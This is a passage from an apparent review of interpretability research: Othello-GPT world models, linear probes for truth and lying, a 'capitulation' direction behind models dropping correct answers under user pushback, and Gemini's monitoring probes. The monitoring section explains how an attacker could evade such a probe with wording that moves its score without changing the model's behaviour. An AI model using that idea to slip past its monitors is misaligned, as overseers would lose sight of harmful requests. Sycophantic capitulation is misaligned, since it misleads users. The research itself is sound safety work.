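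They also tested individual rules. A move can be legal because of one line of discs or another, so they switched off the units that respond to one particular line. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 29 percent of cases when that line made the move legal, and in 9 percent when a different line did. The effect is specific, but in most cases the probability didn't fall that far, so the network must have other ways of finding the move. Singh and colleagues mention 2025 work by Maar on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next without following local rules. The trees also used only "mine", "yours", "empty", the last move and the discs it flipped, so some of the units the trees failed to explain may follow rules stated in terms nobody has tried.

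A model can use local rules and also encode a board. Early rules could write the contents of a square into the activations, and many later rules could then read them. The edits support this, because changing the activations for a single square corrected nearly the whole list of predicted moves. One fixed change would be unlikely to do that if each later rule relied on a separate record of the discs it needed.

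This account fits less well towards the end of a game. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct list of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and even earlier than just the squares that made those moves legal. With few empty squares left and most of them legal, the network may be able to take a shortcut. But it still used its representation of the board, since editing that representation late in the game left an average of only 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edits.

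The network is also less reliable at that stage. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1 percent by move 58. They also trained linear probes, which could separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs, and making a move that only the opponent could make. The result for legality itself is unsurprising, since the network's output is close to a list of legal moves. Cao and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether the directions for the separate kinds of violation affect the network's predictions.

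### How much of the board the network needs

A disc that affects no legal move makes no difference to the next prediction. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore asked whether such networks learn the whole board or only enough of it to find the legal moves. Because ordinary probes give different results for different labels, the researchers used a test that depends only on whether two lists of moves lead to the same board. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network further on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same answer for different lists of moves leading to the same board.

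On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703, and one starting from random weights scored 0.708. The trained transformer was worse at telling different boards apart (0.624 against 0.843), and it was especially likely to treat two boards alike if they had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks of another design, Mamba, to predict the board, the predicted boards often contained mistakes but still had the right legal moves.

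These results count against the idea that a network trained on Othello has a general-purpose internal board it can apply to any new task. They don't contradict the intervention results, because a network may use a board to find legal moves without relying on it when it learns something else. Vafa and colleagues tested how networks learn, rather than what a particular network computes.

A disc that does not matter now may matter ten moves later, so training can lead the network to keep track of it. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary Othello network with a "myopic" one, whose training did not adjust the activations at one move to help with predictions at later moves. Probes recovered the board much less well from the myopic network. But that network was also worse at predicting moves and its training was less stable,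 so the probes' poorer results may be due to poor training in general.

The training games matter too. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work by Vafa and others on a network trained on championship games. It accepted a move after one sequence and rejected it after another that led to the same board. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones led it to produce mostly illegal games. The version trained on random games did not have this problem. The claim that "Othello-GPT represents the board" is therefore incomplete without a statement of which games the network was trained on.

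### Other networks and other games

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Llama-2 and Mistral. After training on all the random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1 percent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent. Yuan and Søgaard also found that a linear map could closely align one model's activations with another's, and considered this much stronger evidence than the probes had given that the models represent the board. This comparison avoids the choice of labels, but, as with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, similarity between models does not show what any of them represents.

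*MetaOthello* (2026) defines a family of games on the same 8-by-8 board, with different starting positions, rules for legal moves and rules for flipping discs. The same list of moves can leave a different board in each game, so the network has to learn the rules from its training games.

The method has carried over to other games more clearly than the particular labels have. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) uses linear probes with 13 labels for each square, one for each kind of piece in each colour and one for an empty square. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) applies similar ideas to mazes and treats a world model as something that preserves the structure of the task and affects what the network does. A board that a probe could decode but no later layer used would fail the second requirement.

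*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on Sudoku organises its representation around the larger groups of cells that the rules constrain, rather than having one feature for each cell. The square-by-square labels used for Othello would therefore have been the wrong description to start with. In both games, the better labels follow the rules the network must apply.

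### The linear representation hypothesis

The second Othello study became early evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features as directions in their activations. The study was a real test of the hypothesis. Nanda reports that, before they knew the result, Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe had detected a representation that was in fact linear, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, had expected a truly nonlinear one.

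The hypothesis has since split into several versions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish the strong hypothesis that networks represent all their features as directions from the weak hypothesis that they represent some features that way. The strong version now has clear counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture, and some recurrent networks store a token's position in a way that depends on the size of the activations.

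The weak version, by contrast, is hard to refute. If a feature turns out not to be linear, a defender can always say that the hypothesis wasn't about that feature. Othello-GPT shows how this could happen. When linear probes failed for "black", a believer in the hypothesis looked for another label and found "mine". The new label then passed a test that the search had not guaranteed it would pass, since one fixed direction changed the predicted moves for both players. But if the search had failed, the believer could have kept looking instead of rejecting the hypothesis.

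Lee, Canby and colleagues propose to avoid this by limiting each claim to one named feature, one model, one location and one set of inputs, with a stated tolerance for error. They also separate the claim that a feature is decodable from the claim that the model uses it. The Othello results no longer conflict when stated this way. At the middle layers of the network trained on random games, "mine" is linearly decodable over both players' turns, but "black" is not. Both are linearly decodable if the inputs include only black's turns.

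Most work that mentions the hypothesis does not test it this carefully. The survey counts 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023, and finds that many assume the hypothesis to justify linear probes or similar tools. The mathematical arguments for it mostly concern a network's last layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers. Nobody has explained this difference.

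## Probes for truth in language models

Othello's rules helped settle which labels mattered to a network that predicts legal moves, but a language model that reads ordinary sentences has no such rulebook. The property researchers would most like to find in its activations is truth. If they could read off whether the model treats a statement as true, they could compare that with what it writes and perhaps catch it lying. Williams and colleagues describe early attempts from 2023, including Azaria and Mitchell's "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying".

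### How to build a truth probe

The method is the same as for the hemisphere probe, with statements in place of cities. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used true and false sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." They ran each sentence through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded the activations at the final full stop, because activations there can depend on every earlier word. They fitted a linear probe at each layer and called the probe's weights the "truth direction" for that layer.

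They measured each probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. From layer 4 of the model's 32 layers onward, the probe was nearly perfect on new sentences of the same kind. But from layer 4 to layer 10, its AUROC was about 0 on sentences containing "not", such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", because it ranked nearly every true sentence below the false ones.

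A simple account of this failure uses two quantities. Let $m$ be 1 if the city is in the country and −1 if it isn't, and let $p$ be 1 for a sentence without "not" and −1 for one with it. The sentence is true when $mp$ is 1.

| Sentence | $m$ | $p$ | $mp$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 (true) |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | 1 | −1 (false) |
| Paris is not in France | 1 | −1 | −1 (false) |
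| Paris is not in Australia | −1 | −1 | 1 (true) |

A probe that reads only $m$ is always right on plain sentences, where $m$ and truth are the same label, and always wrong on sentences with "not". Truth, like the colour of a disc in Othello-GPT, is a product of two factors, and a linear probe cannot recover the product from the factors alone. It can read truth once some layer has combined them.

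Measurements at different layers fit this account. Poulis and colleagues compared a direction that reverses when a sentence contains "not" with one that doesn't. At layer 7, the first explained about 38 percent of the variation related to truth and the second about 10 percent. At layer 12 each explained about 33 percent, and by the middle layers the second explained more. Someone who tested only sentences without "not" at layer 7 could have mistaken a direction that mainly tracks which places go together for a truth direction.

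### Truth and what people say

Classifying negated sentences correctly rules out one alternative to truth, but a probe could still be detecting, for example, whether a sentence is one that people often write. Most true sentences about cities are, and pre-training mainly teaches a model to imitate what people write. For this reason, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that its probes may not measure truth at all.

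To separate truth from popularity, researchers need statements for which the two differ, such as the popular but false claims that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that lightning never strikes the same place twice. A probe that gives both claims low scores is not simply tracking popularity. It could still be tracking agreement with reference books, which is harder to rule out because researchers usually take their labels from those books.

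Arithmetic is a useful test because equations such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 rarely appear in text. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became decodable much later in the network for arithmetic than for simple facts. Truth directions were reliable mainly for facts the model could recall, and became unreliable when checking a statement required several intermediate results. Counting statements showed a similar difference. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" behaved like a simple fact, probably because the model can check each city without counting. With five cities in the list, truth became decodable only in later layers.

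These results could arise because probes for facts detect something like familiarity, or because the model works out truth in different ways for different tasks. Either way, researchers who claim to have found "the truth direction" need to specify the layer, the kind of statement, and the prompt. The prompt matters because telling the model to judge whether each statement was correct changed the direction considerably.

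Better test sentences can show that a probe detects truth, but not that the model uses that information. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the early truth probes failed on new kinds of sentence. They also argued that information in a model counts as a belief only if it causes behaviour that suits its content. According to Williams and colleagues, these criticisms led Marks and Tegmark to build better datasets and to intervene on the activations.

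### Harding's three criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turned this kind of objection into experiments. It proposes a test for each of three conditions for representation that many philosophers accept.

| Criterion | What it requires | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about the property | Train a probe and check it on new inputs |
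| Use | The system uses that information in its task | Reduce the information and see whether the output gets worse |
| Misrepresentation | The activations can be wrong about the property | Correct the information where the model fails and see whether the output improves |

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition. They apply to a network divided at one layer, where the earlier layers produce the activations and the later layers take them as input. In Harvey's terms, the earlier layers are the sender and the later layers are the receiver.

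To test for use, an experimenter would like to reduce the information as the later layers read it. But nobody knows how they read it, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. If $g_Z$ is a probe for the property $Z$ and $a$ is the edit to the activations, the edit must make the probe less certain:

$$H\big(g_Z(a(h))\big) > H\big(g_Z(h)\big)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a truth probe gives "true" a probability of 99 percent before the edit and 60 percent after it, its entropy rises from 0.08 bits to 0.97. The edit must have this effect on every accurate probe that could plausibly resemble the later layers, while leaving the predictions of probes for all other properties nearly unchanged. Harding accepts that no experiment can meet this standard in full. Researchers can approach it by training several probes for $Z$ and choosing a list of rival properties to hold steady.

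The output must also get worse in a way that fits the removed property. Suppose a model is about to continue "the man with the children" with "is", and an experimenter removes the information about whether the subject is singular. If the model now gives "is" and "are" similar probabilities, it was probably using that information. If it switches to "was", its prediction may be worse, but the edit has disturbed something else.

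Harding's example of misrepresentation is a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that its activations mark "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, an experimenter would shift the activations towards "noun", change nothing else, and check whether the model then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an easier version of this test. They take activations from an input that has the property, insert them while the model processes an input that lacks it, and check whether the model becomes more likely to treat the second input as having it. This shows that the activations can cause the model to make mistakes, but not that they caused any of its actual mistakes. Harding also points out that the inserted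 activations are correct only if the model correctly represented the input they came from, which is part of what the experimenter wants to find out.

Both versions need a standard for judging whether an output is better or worse. Harding stipulates the task, so the experimenter chooses the standard. This choice matters a great deal for a truth probe, because a false answer can be a good prediction of text, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia.

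### Removing a property

Elazar and colleagues introduced the best-known removal experiment, amnesic probing, in 2021. Removing one probe's direction can leave other traces of the property behind, as the four-cities example showed. The experimenter therefore trains a linear probe, removes its direction, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until linear probes no longer work. The experimenter then runs the rest of the model and compares its behaviour with its behaviour after the same number of random directions are removed. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much the model's performance depended on that property.

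Harding warns that this procedure may leave some information about the property in place, because a nonlinear probe can sometimes still recover it, and the later layers might do the same. The procedure may also remove information about other properties, because directions for different properties can overlap.

A model with two units shows how removing too much can mislead. Suppose unit 1 is high for claims that people often make, and unit 2 is high for claims that have other signs of being true. Both help separate true from false training sentences, so the truth probe adds them with equal weight. But the later layers use only unit 1 and output "True" whenever it is positive.

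Suppose a true but rather obscure statement has activations (1, 3), and the model answers "True". Removing the probe's direction subtracts the average of the two units, 2, from each, which leaves (−1, 1). Unit 1 is now negative, so the answer changes to "False". The experimenter concludes that the model was using truth, but it was using only how often people make the claim.

Comparing the result with random directions does not prevent this mistake, because a random direction usually overlaps much less with unit 1. A probe for how common a claim is would help, because it would reveal that the edit had changed that too. Testing the model on common falsehoods and obscure truths would also help, because it would show whether the model's answers follow truth or how common a claim is. Harding adds that if two properties nearly always occur together in training, there may be no fact about which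 of them the activations represent. Philosophers met the same difficulty when they asked whether the frog represents flies or small dark moving things.

An edit with no effect is also hard to interpret, because later parts of the model may restore what the edit removed, as Othello-GPT sometimes did with an edited disc. Harding suggests tracking how each later layer's prediction changes, not only the final answer.

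### A truth direction split into features

A direction that a model uses may still contain components that only the probe uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for such components in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded its activations at layer 20 just before it answered "True" or "False". A truth direction from earlier work separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

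They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how much a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

Next they removed the whole truth direction, or sets of 16 features, and counted how many of the model's answers changed.

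| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| The probe's own top 16 features | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The whole direction therefore affects the answers, and 16 features account for about two-thirds of its effect. Removing the probe's own top features changed barely half as many answers as removing the shared ones, even though it reduced the activations' overall size by more than twice as much. The size of the edit alone therefore cannot explain the effect of the shared features. The random features are a weaker comparison, because most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any one input, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing.

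The low figure for the probe's top features also depends on how Tiwari and colleagues chose them, which was only by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's. A feature's contribution to the probe's score is this match multiplied by the feature's activation. A feature with a match of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 adds only 0.09, while one with a match of 0.3 and an activation of 5 adds 1.5. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features using activation as well as match, removing them changed 17.6 percent of answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction. The probe was therefore a useful guide to what the model used, but the features that matched it most closely were not.

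It is less clear what the shared features represent. In one run with 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". This is partly because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, but removing the features still changed about 12 percent of its "True" answers, compared with about 4 percent of its "False" ones.

Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. If about half of the statements were true, removing the model's information about truth should have moved accuracy towards 50 percent, the rate expected by chance. Accuracy instead moved further from 50 percent, so the model must still have had that information from somewhere else. The removed features may have marked the statement as true, or just made the model more likely to output the word "True". By Harding's standard, the experiment is good evidence that the model uses these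 features, but much weaker evidence that it uses them as a sign of truth.

### Giving in to users

Aamir and Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, asked whether a better probe is more likely to find something the model uses. They studied models that answer a trivia question correctly and then abandon the answer when the user objects, for example with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each model, they used only questions on which it sometimes kept its answer and sometimes switched to a wrong one. They subtracted the average activations before it kept its answer from the average before it switched.

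Before collecting any data, they decided that a direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 to count as usable. They later removed three of the directions and measured how often each model reversed a correct answer.

| Model | AUROC | Reversals before removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (failed) | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (passed) | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
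| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (passed) | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only the strongest direction had a detectable effect, reducing reversals from 17.8 to 13.0 percent. The weakest had still predicted reversals better than chance, so a researcher who required only statistical significance would have reported it as a discovery. Aamir and Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction affects the model's behavior.

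Three models are too few to establish that rule. The interval for the smallest model includes a drop of 4.8 points, so its direction may have had an effect that the experiment was too small to detect. The Llama result is better evidence of a decodable direction with little influence, since its interval excludes a drop that large. Qwen2.5-14B, whose direction scored 0.720, would have been a useful fourth case, but Aamir and Adil postponed it to save money. They also used the failed direction in the smallest model as their control. Removing a random direction from Qwen2.5-7B would have shown more directly whether any edit of this size makes that model less likely to change its answer.

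The directions may also partly reflect how the user objected. For a given question, the model reversed its answer after some objections but not others, so the two groups of activations came from differently worded prompts. Qwen2.5-7B reversed its answer more often after plain doubt than after emotional appeals. On 49 questions only the plain objection caused a reversal, and on 15 only the emotional one did. A direction that distinguished these two kinds of objection would therefore predict reversals to some extent.

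Aamir and Adil found a sign of this when they tested individual attention heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57 percent of the heads in the first layer seemed to predict reversals better than chance, compared with 25 percent in the middle layers. The first layer has barely begun to process the words, so it cannot yet reflect whether the model will give in. Removing the direction may therefore have made the model less sensitive to a kind of wording rather than removed a representation of giving in.

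### An answer the model does not give

A probe can sometimes find the right answer in a model's activations even though the model then answers incorrectly. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026), models read short passages that contradicted common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer, and answered yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Ding and Zhang trained linear probes on passages that agreed with common sense, then tested them on 80 questions about passages that didn't.

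In all eight models, the probes found the answer that the passage supported at least 96.9 percent of the time. The models' own answers were right between 35 and 52.5 percent of the time. The passages contradicted what people commonly say, so the probes were not following common opinion, at least in this case.

Ding and Zhang then tested whether the model used the direction. They measured how much Qwen2.5-7B's predictions changed when they swapped cause and effect in a question. Removing the direction at layer 27 reduced this change by 96 percent, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But this test used 30 pairs of questions that agreed with common sense. On the questions that went against common sense, moving the activations along the direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

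Replacing the whole state at layer 27 with one from a matching common-sense question corrected 24 of the model's 42 wrong answers. This shows that something in the state controls the answer, but it is weak evidence that the model was using its information about causes. Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers, so the new state may have carried little more than the other question's finished answer.

The question's format gives better evidence. The same model was right 98.8 percent of the time when it had to choose between two arrows, one from the first thing to the second and one the other way, but only 26.3 percent of the time when it was asked an ordinary yes-or-no question. So the passage's meaning could affect the output. If content depends on a user, some part of the model seems to have used this information in the multiple-choice format, but hardly at all in the yes-or-no format.

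The size of the gap is uncertain because the correct answers partly coincided with the format of the questions, and a probe could have picked up on that. On more carefully controlled questions, which Ding and Zhang consider better evidence, Qwen2.5-14B's yes-or-no answers were as accurate as the probe, so there was no gap. The gap did reappear in five rewordings of the original questions, at 26 points or more each time. A probe trained on one wording averaged only 67 percent accuracy on another.

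This gap doesn't mean that the model is lying. Williams and colleagues note that lying, as philosophers usually define it, requires the speaker to assert something they don't believe. A correct answer in the activations is not yet a belief if the model doesn't use it when it replies. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed that a state is more belief-like the more of their requirements it meets. On that view, the state behind the multiple-choice answers is closer to a belief than one that only a probe can read.

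### Monitoring and explaining

A company that wants to block dangerous requests can use a probe as a monitor, which needs to raise the alarm at the right times. The probe's user is then the operator who acts on the alarm, much as the user of a kitchen thermometer is the person who turns up the heating. For this purpose, it may be enough that the probe can decode the information from the model, including on new inputs, even if the model doesn't use it.

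*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's report on its own monitoring probes, shows how demanding that condition is. The team trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini computes these activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation, whereas having an equally capable model check every request could double the cost of the service.

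Probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. The simplest kind gives each token a score and averages the scores:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $x_j$ the activations at token $j$. Suppose each token in a harmful passage of 50 tokens scores 4, each token of ordinary text scores −1, and the probe classifies a prompt as harmful if its average score is positive. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.5, and the probe detects the passage. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is about −0.98, and the probe misses the same passage, even though the information is as decodable as before.

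Kramár and colleagues therefore tried probes that use the highest score instead of the average. Using single-token scores would make false alarms more likely in long documents, where one harmless word might score high by chance. One of their best probes takes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest result. It made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when asked to classify the prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Errors fell further when Gemini classified the 8 percent of prompts on which the probe was least certain, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

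The work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. Multi-turn conversations and known jailbreaks remained difficult for these probes, and the new methods did little to stop attackers who kept adjusting their prompts until one worked.

All of this could be true even if Gemini didn't use the directions that the probes read. The operator also sets the standard for error by choosing the alarm threshold and how to weigh false alarms against missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. If the probe flags a harmless request from a security engineer, the monitor has made the same kind of mistake as the forester who misjudged a tree's age from its rings, but Gemini need not have misrepresented anything.

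To say that a model gave in *because* it represented the user as annoyed, a researcher has to show that some later part of the model responds to that representation, and that it responds to annoyance rather than to something that usually comes with it. The direction in Llama-3.1-8B predicts reversals somewhat better than chance, so it could help an operator a little, but removing it produced no evidence that it helps cause them.

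Evidence about whether a model uses what a probe reads can matter even to an operator who only wants to monitor the model, because someone may try to evade the monitor. In the Gemma experiment, removing features that ranked high only for the probe moved the probe's score a lot but changed few of the model's answers. An attacker who found wording with the same effect could get past a monitor without changing the model's behavior. This would be harder if the monitor read something the model needed for the harmful task.

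## A small network with several explanations that all pass

If removing a direction changes a model's answers, that effect doesn't depend on what anyone calls the direction, so in this respect interventions seem not to need an observer. But researchers usually want to conclude more than that the answers changed, for instance that a network computes two intermediate results and then combines them. If several such explanations fit every experiment, someone still has to choose between them.

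In a large model, nobody can list every possible explanation to see how many fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, therefore used networks small enough to search almost completely. One had two inputs, two layers of three hidden units and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, a logical function that gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates such as AND and OR, so it makes sense to ask which gates the network uses and where they are.

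### Circuits that work alone

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that can do the task without the rest. For every combination of units and connections, they deleted everything else and ran what was left. In 85 cases, it still computed XOR perfectly.

Méloux and colleagues then tried to read the units in each circuit as logic gates. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit can be read as OR if any activation above 0 counts as "on", or as AND if only 2 does. They accepted a reading if each gate's value, computed from the values of the gates before it, always matched the value read off the unit's activation. This test excludes many readings, but a circuit with two such units may allow either one to be OR as long as the other is AND. The 85 circuits had 45,543 acceptable readings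 in total, an average of about 536 each.

### Swapping one state

Deleting the rest of a network shows what one part can do alone, but that part may do something else in the working network. A stricter test keeps the network whole and changes one of its internal states. This test is based on causal abstraction, the theory that a simple algorithm explains a network if changing a state in the network has the same effect as changing the matching step in the algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that a small network for adding digits meets this standard, because "the two causal processes unfold in the same way, under any intervention".

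An XOR network even smaller than the one Méloux and colleagues trained shows how the test works. Unit 1 adds the two inputs. Unit 2 adds them, subtracts 1, and outputs zero if the result is negative. The network's output is unit 1 minus twice unit 2, and any positive output counts as 1.

| Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
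| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One candidate algorithm computes OR and AND, then answers 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0. An experimenter matches OR to unit 1 and AND to unit 2. She runs the network on (1, 1), then replaces the state of unit 2 with 0, its state for (1, 0). Unit 1 is still at 2, so the output becomes 2, which counts as 1. The matching change in the algorithm leaves OR at 1 and sets AND to 0, which also gives 1.

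An explanation can also fail the test. If she had matched the gates the other way round, the same swap would have replaced the OR of (1, 1) with the OR of (1, 0). Both are 1, so the algorithm would have predicted no change, but the network's answer did change.

With the right matching, the algorithm passes every possible swap. So does a different explanation, in which the hidden layer has already computed XOR and the output unit only copies it. For this explanation, the experimenter matches XOR to the direction "unit 1 minus twice unit 2". If she replaces the hidden layer's value along that direction with the value from another input, the output always changes to match. Both descriptions follow from the same arithmetic, and no further swap can show whether the hidden layer contains OR and AND, which the output unit combines, or the finished answer.

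Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general requirement. Let $N$ be the network, $A$ the algorithm and $i$ a change to the network. One map, $\tau$, translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and another, $\omega$, translates changes. Then

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the change and then making it in the algorithm.

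Méloux and colleagues applied the swap test to their trained XOR network. They counted 56 ways to build XOR from a few gates and tested two. One combines OR with NAND, which outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1. The other combines "A but not B" with "B but not A". They found 159 perfect-scoring ways to match these algorithms to groups of units, including some for each algorithm.

### How far the explanations conflict

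The two algorithms imply different steps inside the network. When both inputs are 1, the OR gate in the first algorithm is on, while both intermediate gates in the second are off. If the first is right, some part of the network detects whether at least one input is on. If the second is right, one part detects whether only the first input is on, and another detects whether only the second is on.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this standard, most of the explanations they found conflict. The standard seems too strict about location. A network may contain the same signal twice, and two circuits that can each compute XOR alone may be backups for each other, so it can be true of both that they are sufficient. The conflict is more serious when two explanations assign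 different gates to the same unit, or when someone claims to have found *the* circuit.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matchings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one matching.

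Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. That gives some reason to hope that a language model, which has to use the same units for many tasks, allows fewer explanations of each. But a larger network can still have many explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers, with only ten units, contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

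### Matching any algorithm to any network

In these experiments, each gate had to match a group of whole units. Most researchers allow more freedom, because trained networks tend to spread information across many units. They convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of them, and convert back. The conversion is usually a rotation, so each new coordinate measures activation along one direction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, 2025) asked what happens if the conversion can be any reversible function.

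They proved that any network then fits any algorithm for its task, given five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer. Every answer must be reachable from some activations at every layer. The algorithm's steps must fit into the network's layers in the right order. Finally, the network must solve the task.

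The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because each input produces its own pattern of activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input and assign it whatever intermediate results the algorithm would have. The map can also turn a swapped state back into activations that produce the answer the algorithm would give, since every answer is reachable. The same kind of freedom lets an unlimited probe decode anything the input determines, which is why Xu and colleagues defined V-information for limited readers.

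The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They used a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for this task checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. When the map was a rotation, the share of swaps that came out as this algorithm predicts fell sharply at the network's third layer. A researcher could have concluded that the results of the two checks were in the earlier layers. With a reversible neural network as the map, that share was nearly 100% at every layer, so it no longer distinguished the earlier layers from the later ones.

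The maps also worked on networks that could not do the task. They still scored above 80 percent on the network for comparing pairs when its weights were random. Sutter and colleagues then gave Pythia language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm, which checks the order of the names, matched the untrained models perfectly at every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters.

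The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The map must have supplied the ability that the models lacked. It was trained on many swaps labelled with the correct answers, so it could learn which edit makes a model produce the right name. Hewitt and Liang's worry that a probe may have learned the task itself applies to the map too.

Some algorithms were harder to fit. One that copies the first object and then works out the answer in a single step scored about 50 percent with every kind of map, no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues suspect their maps were too small. Geiger and colleagues describe the maps as strikingly difficult to learn, but this is true only for that algorithm.

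### Putnam's rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam reached a similar conclusion in 1988. He argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. If so, nobody could explain a mind by saying that the brain runs a certain program, because a rock would run it too.

Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock's exact physical state never repeats, because radiation from outside keeps altering it. We can call its states during those seven minutes $s_1$ to $s_7$. If A stands for "$s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$" and B for "$s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$", the rock goes through ABABABA, just as a machine that alternates between states A and B does. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs.

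Chalmers replied that the mapping covers only what the rock happened to do, not what it would have done under other conditions, such as on a warmer day. A real implementation would have made the same transitions if conditions had been slightly different, and would also have followed the rules for states that never came up.

Chalmers then showed that this requirement is weaker than it looks. Suppose an object contains a clock, meaning a part that reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, meaning a part that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock provides reliable transitions, and the dial's unused settings can stand for the states that never came up. Any such object implements every automaton without inputs. He therefore turned to machines whose states have several components, each of which needs its own physical counterpart.

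Geiger and colleagues see Sutter's theorem as a stronger form of Putnam's argument, because it holds even under these demands. The algorithm's steps have separate counterparts in the network, and changing one has the predicted effect. Putnam could assign states freely because no two moments in the rock's history were alike, and Sutter and colleagues could similarly do so because no two inputs produced the same activations. But their theorem allows much less than Putnam's argument, because it applies only to algorithms that give the same answers as the network. It leaves open only how an XOR network computes XOR, so it can't be used to argue that the network does addition.

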